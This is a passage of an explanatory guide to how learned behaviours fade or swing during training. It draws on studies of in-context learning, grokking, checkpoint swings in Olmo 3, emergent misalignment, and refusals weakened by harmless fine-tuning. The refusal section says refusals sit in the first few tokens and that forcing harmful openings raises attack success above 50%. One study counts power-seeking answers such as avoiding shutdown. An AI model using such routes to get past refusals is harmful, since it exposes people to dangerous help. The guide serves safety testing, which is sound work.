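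f(x) = w(x) g(x) + (1 − w(x)) h(x)

Here x is the whole prompt, including its query. The predictor g memorises a separate answer for each query. The predictor h averages the labels in the prompt, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query. The model learns a gate w(x), between 0 and 1, that favours whichever predictor has the smaller error on x.

Memorising starts badly because the model has to learn each query separately. If there are C possible labels and the model has seen a query N times, the extra loss from limited experience is roughly

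((C − 1) / 2) × (ln N) / N

With ten labels, this comes to about 0.21 after 100 examples, 0.03 after 1,000 and 0.004 after 10,000. The in-context predictor can be useful much sooner, but irrelevant labels in the prompt always add a little error to its average. In the paper's example settings, one irrelevant label among eight keeps its loss above about 0.028. If each query always has the same label, memorising becomes better soon after the thousandth example. A rare query takes longer to reach that many examples, so ICL should last longer for it.

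The researchers found this pattern in small transformers. In-context learning (ICL) disappeared sooner for common classes than for rare ones, and lasted longer with 95 rare classes than with 5. With enough noise in the inputs, memorising stayed unreliable and ICL did not disappear. Most of these results come from comparing separate networks trained on larger and larger datasets, so they are less direct evidence about what happens between the checkpoints of one run.

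In these experiments a tenth of the prompts contained no example of the query's class, so ICL could never do as well as memorising. Chan and colleagues leave open why ICL fades when both strategies could in theory do equally well, as in the Omniglot task. They also found such cases in which ICL lasted.

They also tested the idea on Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on eight questions and answers about where people live, such as that a woman called Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. They then asked the same questions with prompts saying that the person lived somewhere else. The original model always followed the prompt, while the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorised city. Even when the fine-tuned model followed the prompt, it gave the memorised city a higher probability than the original model did. Training on new data caused this change, so the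 experiment does not show that ICL fades by itself in language models.

### Trading fit against complexity

A strategy can also appear early because it is simple. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained transformers on the same linear-rule task that Turnbull and Simon used for their kernel machines. A network can learn the general solution, which is to work out the rule from the examples in the prompt, or it can memorise the training rules. When there were 16 to 128 training rules, the error on new rules first fell and then rose. With 362 or more, the network learned the general solution and kept it.

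The researchers borrowed an explanation from Bayesian statistics, where the preferred solution after n examples is approximately the one with the lowest value of

F = nℓ + λ ln n

The symbol ℓ stands for the solution's average loss and λ for its complexity. Roughly speaking, λ counts how many weights the solution has to set precisely, and researchers estimate it by measuring how much the loss rises when they change the weights slightly. Suppose memorising has a loss that is lower by 0.01 but a λ that is higher by 20. The general solution then has the lower F until n reaches about 20,000, because 0.01 × 20,000 and 20 × ln 20,000 are both close to 200. If the gap in loss is only 0.005, the switch comes at about 43,000 examples. (These numbers are invented.)

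With more rules in the training set, the gap in loss shrinks and memorising becomes more complex, so the switch should come later. Carroll and colleagues measured both quantities and found the expected trends, except that the estimated complexity of memorising levelled off above 32 rules. The formula describes Bayesian inference, and nobody has shown that ordinary training follows it exactly. The formula also implies that every network should eventually switch to memorising, but the networks trained on many rules never did. Carroll and colleagues do not know whether those networks were too small, had trained too briefly, had become less able to change, or were following a different principle.

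*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* uses the trade-off to make numerical predictions. The researchers measured a strategy's complexity by compressing its code and data into the smallest file they could. With three fitted constants, their formula closely predicted the outputs of transformers throughout training in each of three small-scale settings. Doubling the number of training tasks more than doubled the time until the fade. In theory, the fade might never happen if the two strategies give nearly the same answers on the training data. In one setting, however, networks trained on many tasks were still drifting slowly towards memorising.

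Turnbull and Simon argue that the general solution is an unfinished version of the memorising one, and that the number of tasks is not what matters. In their account, a learner first picks up the average of the training rules, then enough to handle almost any linear rule, and finally the finer statistical details of the particular rules in its training set. Their kernel machines go through these stages even though they have no circuits that could form and compete.

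The researchers tested the idea on 12-layer transformers with 256 training rules each. The sets of rules differed mainly in kurtosis, which reflects how often extreme values occur. The network trained on an ordinary random set began to memorise first, and one trained on a set with 30% of the usual kurtosis began later. When they removed the excess kurtosis completely, the network kept the general solution for the whole run. An explanation based only on the number of tasks would not predict this difference. The result comes from linear rules alone, and it is unclear what the equivalent change to ordinary text would be.

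### Losing a general solution on less data

Networks can also move from memorising to a general solution, as in grokking, where a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to answer new ones. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to weight decay, which favours small weights. They call a strategy efficient if it can give confident answers with small weights. Memorising needs larger weights as the dataset grows, because there is more to store, whereas a general rule covers additional examples without needing larger weights. The general rule therefore becomes more efficient than memorising once the dataset exceeds a critical size.

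A network should therefore lose a general rule if its training continues on too little data. Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained the networks on the full dataset until test accuracy was perfect, then continued on a subset of it. If the subset was smaller than a certain size, test accuracy fell sharply to nearly zero, even though the general rule still gave the right answer for every example in the subset. They call this ungrokking, and also found it in other tasks.

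This counts as overwriting here because the data changed, but it shows that a developer can make a model lose a behaviour just by leaving examples out. Moving from a large training set to a small fine-tuning set might have a similar effect. The comparison is loose because Varma and colleagues kept training until the networks had settled, and fine-tuning is usually much shorter.

Varma and colleagues suggest that efficiency also explains why weight decay preserved ICL in the Omniglot task. In their theory, the strength of weight decay affects how fast a network changes but not where it ends up. Their results on ungrokking fit this, but on Omniglot the strength made a large difference. Those runs may have ended before the networks settled. They also acknowledge that grokking can happen without weight decay, so efficiency can't be the whole explanation.

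### Where the explanations agree and differ

In all these explanations, a behaviour fades because something else does better on the training objective, and most of them predict that it fades later when there is more to memorise. Suppose the hotel has trained its model on 10,000 questions about 300 notice sheets, and then continues with 50 questions about five sheets. The model now has very little to memorise and sees each sheet far more often. The explanations based on error, complexity and efficiency all predict a greater risk that the model stops reading the sheet.

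Whether a change to the data makes ICL last depends on how it affects ICL relative to memorising. Chan and colleagues made ICL last by adding noise to the inputs, which made memorising harder. In the experiments behind the circuit account, ICL lasted when the query and its match were identical pictures, which made ICL easier. More variation in the data can therefore help or hurt ICL, so a developer who adds it has to work out which strategy the variation will hinder more.

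The explanations differ when two strategies reach the same prediction loss. In the circuit model with μ = 0, the strategy that forms first stays. According to Varma and colleagues, weight decay can still replace it with one that needs smaller weights, as it does in grokking. The first strategy may therefore not last in a run with weight decay, which is common in training language models. The two explanations can be reconciled if μ includes the weight penalty as well as the prediction error.

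The tests of the circuit, complexity and efficiency explanations all used small networks and artificial tasks, as did the work on kurtosis. The only direct test on a language model used Gemini Nano 1, and it involved eight new facts, not continued training on the same data. Developers of large models can use these theories to decide which rival strategies to test for, but cannot yet use them to calculate the training step at which a behaviour will fade.

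## Check whether the behaviour swings between checkpoints

Most of the explanations so far describe a network that changes strategy once and keeps the new one. Some networks instead switch back and forth for as long as training lasts, so whether the finished model has the good behaviour can depend on the step at which its developers happened to stop.

### Two grammar rules in one network

Qin and colleagues examined such swings in their small transformers that turn statements into questions. In one training example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network can produce this question with a word-order rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "does") to the front, or with a structural rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules move the same word in this sentence.

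The structural rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into the correct question "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the word-order rule turns it into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The OOD test contains only sentences for which the two rules give different results. A network scores 100% if it follows the structural rule, 0% if it follows the word-order rule and about 25% if it guesses.

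Most of the training sets combined 50,000 questions with 50,000 statements that the network only had to repeat. These statements strongly affected which rule the network used for questions. Some have a clause, such as "who doesn't sing", between the subject and its verb. A network that looks only at neighbouring words predicts such statements badly, so training on them favours the structural rule. When the training set contained no statements of this kind, the network did not learn the structural rule with any of the 50 seeds.

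The researchers trained each network for 300,000 steps and tested a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. Accuracy on ordinary questions held at 100%, but on the OOD test some networks swung widely between low and high scores, mostly after the training loss had levelled off. To measure this, the researchers used total variation, the average size of the change from one checkpoint to the next:

TV = (1/|T|) Σₜ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

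Here Accₜ is the OOD accuracy at checkpoint t, and |T| is the number of changes in the sum.

From checkpoint 3 onwards in the hotel's altered-sheet test, the persistent model scores 95, 96, 94 and 96, so its total variation is (1 + 2 + 2)/3, or 1.7 points. The transient model scores 95, 70, 30 and 5, which gives a total variation of 30 points. The oscillating model scores 95, 8, 93 and 11, which gives 85 points. The measure ignores direction, so a developer still needs to look at the curve to distinguish a decline from moderate swings.

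### Which runs settle

The runs that settled ended at either 0% or 100%. The less steady a run was, the less consistently the finished network applied either rule.

Qin and colleagues varied the mix of repeated statements, from all favouring the structural rule to 99% favouring the word-order rule. Lopsided mixes usually produced steady runs. With more balanced mixes, more runs kept swinging, and those that settled could end with either rule. Some runs were still swinging at the end of training even though the learning rate had fallen steadily, so large training steps can't be the whole cause.

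The number of different sentence structures (syntax trees) among the repeated statements also mattered. The table gives the results for statements that favour the structural rule.

| Different structures | OOD score during training | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Steady | Memorised structures, with no general rule |
| 5 to 20 | Swings | No single rule that it applied consistently |
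| At least 50 | Steady | The structural rule |

When trained on very few structures, the network applied the structural rule to sentences that resembled the ones it had repeated, but guessed on very different ones. A network can therefore score steadily without having learned a general rule. Adding variety can also make training less steady before making it steadier, because a network trained on ten structures has too many to memorise but too few to settle on a rule.

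The same three ranges appeared when 99% of the statements favoured the word-order rule, except that the most varied data now led to that rule. Qin and colleagues caution that results from such controlled tasks may not apply to larger models or to training on many tasks at once.

### Swings in the pretraining of large models

Wen and colleagues looked for swings in models trained on real text. They tested pretraining checkpoints from two families of open models, Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion weights) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). These models had trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as a common rule of thumb recommends for their size, so too little training doesn't explain the swings.

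In five of the six tests, the model can respond to a misleading cue or solve the problem. The sixth tests whether it can connect scattered facts about a person.

| Test | Example | Answer from the cue | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Reviews with swapped labels, then a favourable review | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | Equations that all have the solution 83, then 89 = 73 + a | 83 | 16 |
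| Successive answers | Sums with the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on, then 68 − 60 | The next number | 8 |
| Surprising facts | Obvious truths and falsehoods, then "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" | False | True |
| Intuitive answers | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more; what does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Hidden identity | At least 90 minor facts about an unnamed historical figure, then a question about his doctor | None defined | The doctor's name |

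A short version of the successive-answers prompt would be "8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2, 192 − 189 = 3, 68 − 60 =". A model that calculates gives 8, and one that continues the sequence gives 4. The real prompts contain 32 solved sums, so the sequence leads to 33. The model counts as correct if it gives the right answer a higher probability than the next number in the sequence.

On this test, described earlier, the larger Olmo 3 model fell from 81% to 0% and rebounded to 81.7% about 2.2 trillion tokens into training. Each change happened within 20 billion tokens, about 1% of the training up to that point. A model with no leaning towards either the right answer or the next number in the sequence would score about 50%. A score of 0% means the model gave the next number a higher probability than the right answer every time.

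Such a change doesn't show up in the loss, probably because the two strategies rarely disagree in ordinary text. Suppose they disagree on one token in 100,000. If the probability of the correct token in those cases falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the loss on that token rises from 0.11 to 4.6, but the average loss rises by only 0.000045. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* reports that the loss on individual pieces of text can rise or fall suddenly while the overall loss falls smoothly.

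Wen and colleagues also found swings on the other tests and in Apertus, though the Apertus curves show less detail because it has only about 40 public checkpoints, compared with hundreds for Olmo 3. In the hidden-identity test, when the hidden figure was Hitler, the larger Olmo 3 model named him about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on follow-up questions swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. These results are striking, but there were only five questions per figure, each asked 200 times, so a changed answer to one question could move the score by 20 points.

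Smaller models were sometimes steadier because they never stopped following the cue. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 scored near 0% throughout pretraining at counting letters after examples that all had the same answer. It also kept giving the intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball problem, while the larger model's answers to such problems began to swing after enough training.

### The same fine-tuning can have opposite effects

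Swings in pretraining can also change how a model responds to later training. Researchers had earlier found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a series of pretraining checkpoints in this way and measured how much it changed the probability of misaligned answers to general questions, such as what to do when you've had enough of your husband.

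The fine-tuning made some checkpoints measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect changed direction repeatedly over pretraining. A developer who fine-tunes one checkpoint on risky data and finds no harm therefore can't assume the same data would be harmless at the next checkpoint.

The ability to combine facts from fine-tuning data also swung between checkpoints. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints on statements about an unnamed city, such as its distance from Beijing, and asked which city it was. They suggest that the internal representations needed for this task may break and recover during pretraining, but did not observe this directly.

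### Is it only noise?

Small tests give unreliable scores, but the successive-answers test has 494 questions. If the questions were independent, a score of 81% would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, far too small to explain a fall to zero. But they all contain the same cue, so a change in how the model responds to it can affect every answer at once and cause larger swings.

Ordinary variation between checkpoints is also much smaller. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that scores on a science benchmark stayed within a range of 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-weight models. Wen and colleagues used their own method on ten ordinary datasets and found steady scores throughout pretraining. According to the first version of their work, a blog post from May 2026, the models scored between 80% and 100% on the review and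 topic datasets when the labels were correct. Scores swung only when the researchers flipped the labels on the same texts.

The paraphrase results are further evidence against random noise. A language model rewrote two sets of film reviews in different words. Checkpoints that did well on one version tended to do well on the others, which independent errors would not produce.

A second possible explanation, the choice of metric, doesn't account for the swings. Accuracy can exaggerate a small change, because an answer goes from correct to wrong when the probability of the correct option falls from 0.51 to 0.49. But Wen and colleagues also plotted the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, and those curves swung too. In every test except the hidden-identity one, the researchers compared set answers and did not need the model to write a reply, so formatting errors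 can't explain those results either.

The optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, might also push the model back and forth between behaviours. To test this, the researchers took Olmo 3 checkpoints, restored the optimizer's saved state and trained for one more step on random pretraining text. The probabilities hardly changed, even with a very high learning rate of 0.01. This rules out a model so delicately balanced that any single step would flip its behaviour, but the behaviour could still drift gradually over the many steps between checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart.

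Finally, they averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints along the swinging curve. If the weights were only moving around a good central point, the averaged model should lie close to that point and behave steadily. On the successive-answers test, averaging reduced the swings but did not remove them.

Averaging scores is different from averaging weights. Heineman and colleagues found that averaging scores across checkpoints made benchmarks more reliable for comparing models. But Olmo 3's scores of 81%, 0% and 81.7% average to 54%, which is far from the score of any of the three models.

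### What might cause the swings

The experiments show large, repeated changes in behaviour that ordinary noise does not explain. Wen and colleagues suggest that these changes happen because strategies that generalise compete for the network's limited capacity with shallow ones from early in training. They think the text in each stretch of pretraining may determine which strategy prevails. The blog post described the behaviours as different algorithms implemented by different circuits. The later paper leaves that description out of its summary and says only that the data "may decide" the outcome.

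Some of the evidence fits this account. Larger models solved the problems more often, and when the researchers continued training on text selected to favour one behaviour, the swings settled towards that behaviour. The second result is evidence that the data plays a role, but it came from one test on one model. Neither result measures how much capacity a strategy needs, and larger models differ from smaller ones in more than capacity. Qin and colleagues' networks also swung when the data didn't clearly favour either rule, and nobody showed that those networks had run out of capacity.

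The swings seem to vary by dataset rather than reflect one general ability turning on and off. On the flipped-label test, the correlation across checkpoints was only 0.43 between two sets of film reviews, and below 0.1 between sentiment and topic datasets. Wen and colleagues suggest that longer reviews contain more words, such as "happy", that cue the usual label. Correlations were higher in the larger models, but even with those, a developer should not treat success on one dataset as evidence about the others.

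Simple measures of the network's internals did not reliably identify the good checkpoints either. The researchers tried several measures of complexity and, for each one, picked the layer of the network where it worked best. The average correlations with performance were 0.35 to 0.56, but picking the best layer gave even a random measure a correlation of 0.4. Some checkpoints that generalised well had complex internal representations and others had simple ones.

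### Why did OLMo 2 look steady?

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) also followed OOD scores during fine-tuning, in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. They trained OPT, an older family of language models, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their OOD test included pairs with the same words but different meanings, such as "The chef thanked the waiter" and "The waiter thanked the chef" (an invented example). A model that relies on shared words will wrongly judge that one follows from the other.

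In some runs, the out-of-distribution (OOD) score fluctuated heavily, and the researchers concluded that the model was changing strategy. Scores on 50 random test examples correlated at 0.99 with scores on the full test, so the choice of examples doesn't explain the swings.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) found the same instability in OPT but not in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They fine-tuned both families on 32, 64 or 128 examples and tested them on seven out-of-distribution datasets, with three runs for each combination.

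Steadiness means little for some OLMo 2 models, because they had barely learned the task and so had almost no ability to lose. With 128 examples from one dataset, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 61% on its training task and between 51% and 57% on the OOD tests, where guessing gives 50%.

The 32-billion-weight model is better evidence. It averaged 87% on the same training task and 82% on its best OOD test, and the curves Boglioni and colleagues show for this size do not swing as OPT's do. But the scores on that OOD test had a spread of 25 points across the three runs, so a steady curve within one run does not mean that another run will end in the same place.

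The experiments on OPT and OLMo 2 used the same tests and fine-tuning method, so the difference between their results probably comes from the models. This does not explain why Olmo 3's behaviour swung between checkpoints in Wen and colleagues' experiments, which used a different model, tests and training stage.

There is some evidence that OLMo 2 can swing as well. When Ettinger and colleagues chose benchmarks for developing Olmo 3, they examined the last 50 pretraining checkpoints of the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2, along with other models. They dropped several two-answer benchmarks because models tended to switch between favouring the more common answer and favouring the less common one. If 60% of the correct answers are "yes", a model that switches from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" drops from 60% to 40% without any change in its knowledge.

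A similar bias could contribute to the swings on Wen and colleagues' true-or-false questions, but it can't explain the result on successive answers, because the correct numbers vary from question to question.

Wen and colleagues found swings with both fine-tuning and prompting, so the contrast between the two matters less than it seems. In their fine-tuning experiments, they started from many pretraining checkpoints and compared the results. Boglioni and colleagues started from one finished model and followed it through a short run, training only a small set of added weights. A model could be steady during that run and still respond differently if fine-tuned from a different pretraining checkpoint.

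The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Testing OLMo 2's pretraining checkpoints with Wen and colleagues' prompts would show whether the model family matters. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 with Boglioni and colleagues' method would show whether its behaviour also swings within a single fine-tuning run.

### Prompts close to a tipping point

Wen and colleagues designed their prompts so that a misleading cue competes with the right answer. A sceptic could object that, with such prompts, a small change in the model's weights produces a large change in its answers.

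Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula that makes the objection more precise. They gave language models growing numbers of examples of an unusual behaviour, such as answering as a particular personality would. The probability that the model followed the examples rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. Without any other intervention, their formula is

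log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of following the examples to the probability of not following them. N is the number of examples, b is the model's initial leaning, γ sets how strongly the examples influence the model, and α makes each further example count for less. The formula also described a task with flipped sentiment labels.

Suppose γ is 1 and α is 0.5, and that further training shifts b slightly. The table gives the resulting probability of following the examples. (The values are invented.)

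| b | With 16 examples | With 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 73% | 99.9% |
| −4 | 50% | 99.8% |
| −5 | 27% | 99.3% |

The same change in b has a large effect with 16 examples and almost none with 100. If all questions had the same log-odds, accuracy with 16 examples would drop straight from 100% to 0% as b passed −4. Bigelow and colleagues varied the prompts and internal signals of finished models, not the pretraining checkpoint, so applying their formula to pretraining is an extrapolation.

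The objection could explain why ordinary benchmarks stay steady while these tests swing. It also means that a model scoring 0% may still be able to calculate, but with that ability having slightly less influence on its answer than the sequence does.

The single-step experiment shows that one update is not enough to switch the checkpoints' behaviour. How much the model has changed between checkpoints depends on the size of the swings in probability. If two answers share all the probability, a change from 55% to 45% needs a shift of only 0.4 in the log-odds, which would be a minor change in the model that accuracy exaggerates. A change from 95% to 5% needs a shift of 5.9, which would be a substantial change in the model.

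The insecure-code results are harder to explain this way, because those tests do not use a prompt full of misleading examples. But some of these effects were small, so a change of sign does not always mean a large change in behaviour.

A developer can investigate by varying the strength of the cue. The hotel could test each checkpoint with one, five and twenty earlier sheets that all say 7, followed by a sheet that says 8. If the model copies the 8 in every case, small changes in its weights are less likely to matter. If it fails only after twenty sheets, the hotel has to consider whether real guests' prompts will ever contain that much repetition. For a safety behaviour, a tipping point is a weakness even if ordinary prompts are far from it, because an attacker can search for prompts that are close to it.

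### What one measurement is worth

A score from a single checkpoint can suggest the wrong direction of change. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested how often a reasoning version of Olmo 3 expressed power-seeking ideas in its answers, such as avoiding shutdown. The rate was 25% after training on sample answers, 46% at step 200 of reinforcement learning and 12% at the end.

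A developer who tested only at step 200 would conclude that reinforcement learning had made the model worse, while one who tested only the finished model would conclude that it had improved it. The test had just 76 items, and the rate was 34% at step 175 and 38% at step 275, so the sharp peak may be partly due to chance. The fall to 12% is much clearer. Two AI judges agreed on only 55% of the answers at the peak, compared with 88% at the end, so the exact rates are uncertain.

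Swings also affect which models developers release. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that scores fluctuated between nearby checkpoints in the reinforcement-learning runs behind two released models. All the checkpoints passed at least 14 of 19 test cases, and each run had a stretch in which they passed at least 18. The developers therefore tested checkpoints at closer intervals in promising parts of the runs and released checkpoints with the highest score in each run.

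Testing more checkpoints from one training run does not show how much the behaviour varies between runs. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) finds that a model's tendency to disclose its own failures can vary when developers repeat reinforcement learning. It recommends measuring such behaviours over several retrainings, because they may vary if the training objective does not include them.

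If the hotel's model scores 95% on the altered sheets at one checkpoint, the hotel should test the checkpoints on either side, using several kinds of sheet. Scores of 94% and 96% would suggest that copying is steady for now. A neighbouring score of 8% would mean that the 95% applies only to that checkpoint, and the hotel would have to test the exact checkpoint it intends to use.

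## Test whether refusals survive fine-tuning, and whether they can be recovered

The swings in large models happened while the mixture of training text stayed the same. A company that fine-tunes a finished chat model deliberately changes the data, and the model can lose behaviour that the new data don't cover. Researchers have studied this loss most closely in refusals of harmful requests. Their evidence comes from real chat models, so it needs less extrapolation than the work on small networks.

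Suppose the hotel takes a chat model that refuses to help forge passports and fine-tunes it on thousands of questions about rooms and meals. Although none of the examples involves forgery, the model may become more willing to help forgers, and a test with altered breakfast sheets would not reveal this.

### How developers train refusals and measure their loss

A pretrained model has learned to continue whatever text it receives, so it often complies with harmful requests. During post-training, developers teach it to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals. They usually then use preference training or reinforcement learning (RL) to make refusals more likely than harmful answers.

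The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers when it should refuse. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, define it in essentially this way:

ASR = (1/|H|) Σₓ 1[the judge rates the answer to x as unsafe]

H is the set of harmful requests, |H| is their number, and x is one request. The bracket is 1 if the judge rates the answer as unsafe and 0 otherwise. If 33 of 330 answers are unsafe, the ASR is 10%. Despite the name, researchers often measure ASR with plain requests that use no trick to get round the refusal.

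Many studies use the 330 requests from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which has 30 requests for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited. Another language model normally judges the answers, but studies differ in what they count as harmful. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) counts every score of 3 or more. A developer should therefore use the same requests and judge to compare the attack success rate (ASR) before and after fine-tuning, and should not compare figures from different studies.

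### Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues published the first widely cited evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. They fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. After one pass through the data, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. A second collection, Dolly, had a similar but smaller effect. Deliberately harmful training data raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate far more, from 1.8% to 91.8%.

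Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so a test that omits those subjects could miss much of the damage. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further. More passes through the data did not always do so, perhaps because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on narrow, harmless tasks and measured ASR on the 330 requests. The table gives the results in per cent.

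| Model | Before | After database queries | After school maths | After summarising chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 18.5 | 7.6 | 30.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 34.5 | 29.4 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 27.0 | 14.5 | 33.9 |

The smallest change was in Qwen after fine-tuning on maths, where unsafe answers rose from 40 to 48, which could be chance. The other changes are harder to attribute to chance. GPT-4.1, a commercial model from 2025, went from 0% unsafe answers to 12.4% after fine-tuning on database queries.

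Guo and colleagues report much larger losses after fine-tuning on Alpaca. They compared full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. They also tracked scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%.

| Model and method | ASR before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU before | MMLU after 5,000 |
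|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 71.7 |

When all of Llama's weights were trained, its exam score fell almost to the level of guessing after 5,000 examples, and a developer would throw such a model away. The LoRA result for Llama is more worrying in practice, because the exam score dropped by only about three points while ASR rose from 6.2% to 44.8%. A developer who checked only general ability could have released that model.

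Refusals may be lost because a few of the harmless examples push the weights directly against refusal. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with refusal, using two methods of ranking them. The attack success rate usually rose less than with random examples, but it still reached between 53% and 71% in Llama models. Filtering out the worst examples would therefore not have prevented the loss of refusals.

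### Refusals that depend on the opening words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the pretrained version of this model, which had no safety training, begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The model had already learned in pretraining that text starting as a refusal usually continues as one.

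The researchers then compared the chat model with the pretrained one at each position in a set of harmful answers. They measured how much the two models' next-token probabilities differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the chat model's probability for token i and qᵢ the pretrained model's. If only two tokens are possible and the models give them probabilities of 90:10 and 10:90, D is 1.76. For 55:45 and 50:50 it is 0.005. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the pretrained model would. When the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, ASR rose from near zero to over 50%.

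Ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to learn anything beyond opening with a refusal. People who write sample refusals refuse from the start, not partway through a harmful answer. In RL, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely goes on to produce harmful text that training could penalise.

This could explain why refusals disappear so fast. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, the probabilities of the first tokens changed most. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. They suggest that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals in the same way. That is plausible, since a model that learns to start every reply with a direct answer is less likely to open with an apology. However, this experiment used only harmful data.

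Developers can make refusals affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order of training and measures how strongly the model suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. It reports that average suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. The models also coped better with forced openings, but that doesn't test whether refusals survive further fine-tuning.

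### A damaged route from recognising harm to refusing

Guo and colleagues looked for the change inside the network rather than at different positions in the answer. They propose that a chat model first forms an internal representation of a request as harmful, and that its last layers then use this representation to produce a refusal. On their account, fine-tuning on harmless data leaves the representation in place but damages the later step.

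To follow the two responses through the network, they used a logit lens, which converts the internal state after each layer into scores for possible next tokens. They calculated

margin = (highest score of a refusal token) − (highest score of a compliance token)

In a Llama model with extra safety training, the refusal score exceeded the compliance score in the late layers, so the model refused. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the refusal signal no longer determined the answer.

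The researchers also copied internal states between the two models. Copying the safe model's state after the final layer into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the difference in margin. A high figure is expected here because the state after the final layer almost completely determines the next token in any model, so copying it should transfer nearly any change in the first word. Copying earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative because it places much of the change late in the network.

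Guo and colleagues also measured sharpness, which is how strongly the probability of a given answer reacts to small changes in the weights. After the 100 examples, sharpness in part of the last layer rose 11.2 times for refusals and only 1.2 times for answers to science questions. They conclude that the route to refusal had become fragile. However, sharpness also tends to rise when the refusal becomes less likely, whatever the reason. For a single token with probability p, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p, which is 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.9 at p = 0.1. The extra sharpness may therefore be partly a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

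### Refusals that are too uniform to last

The wording of the refusals in the safety training may also matter. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information", whereas the most common opening of its answers to harmless instructions appeared in about 1% of them. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* argues that a model learns such a stock phrase as an isolated special case, which later training can easily overwrite.

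They compared fixed refusals with an unrelated fixed sentence and with natural refusals, which explain what is wrong with the particular request. Models learned either fixed text almost perfectly within about 100 steps, whatever the request. The fixed refusal also produced a much larger gradient in the output layer, 58.6 compared with 7.3 for a natural refusal.

The researchers then gave three pretrained models safety training with one of the two kinds of refusal, before fine-tuning them on 10,000 harmless examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

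| Model | Refusals in training | After safety training | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 49.3 | 74.8 |
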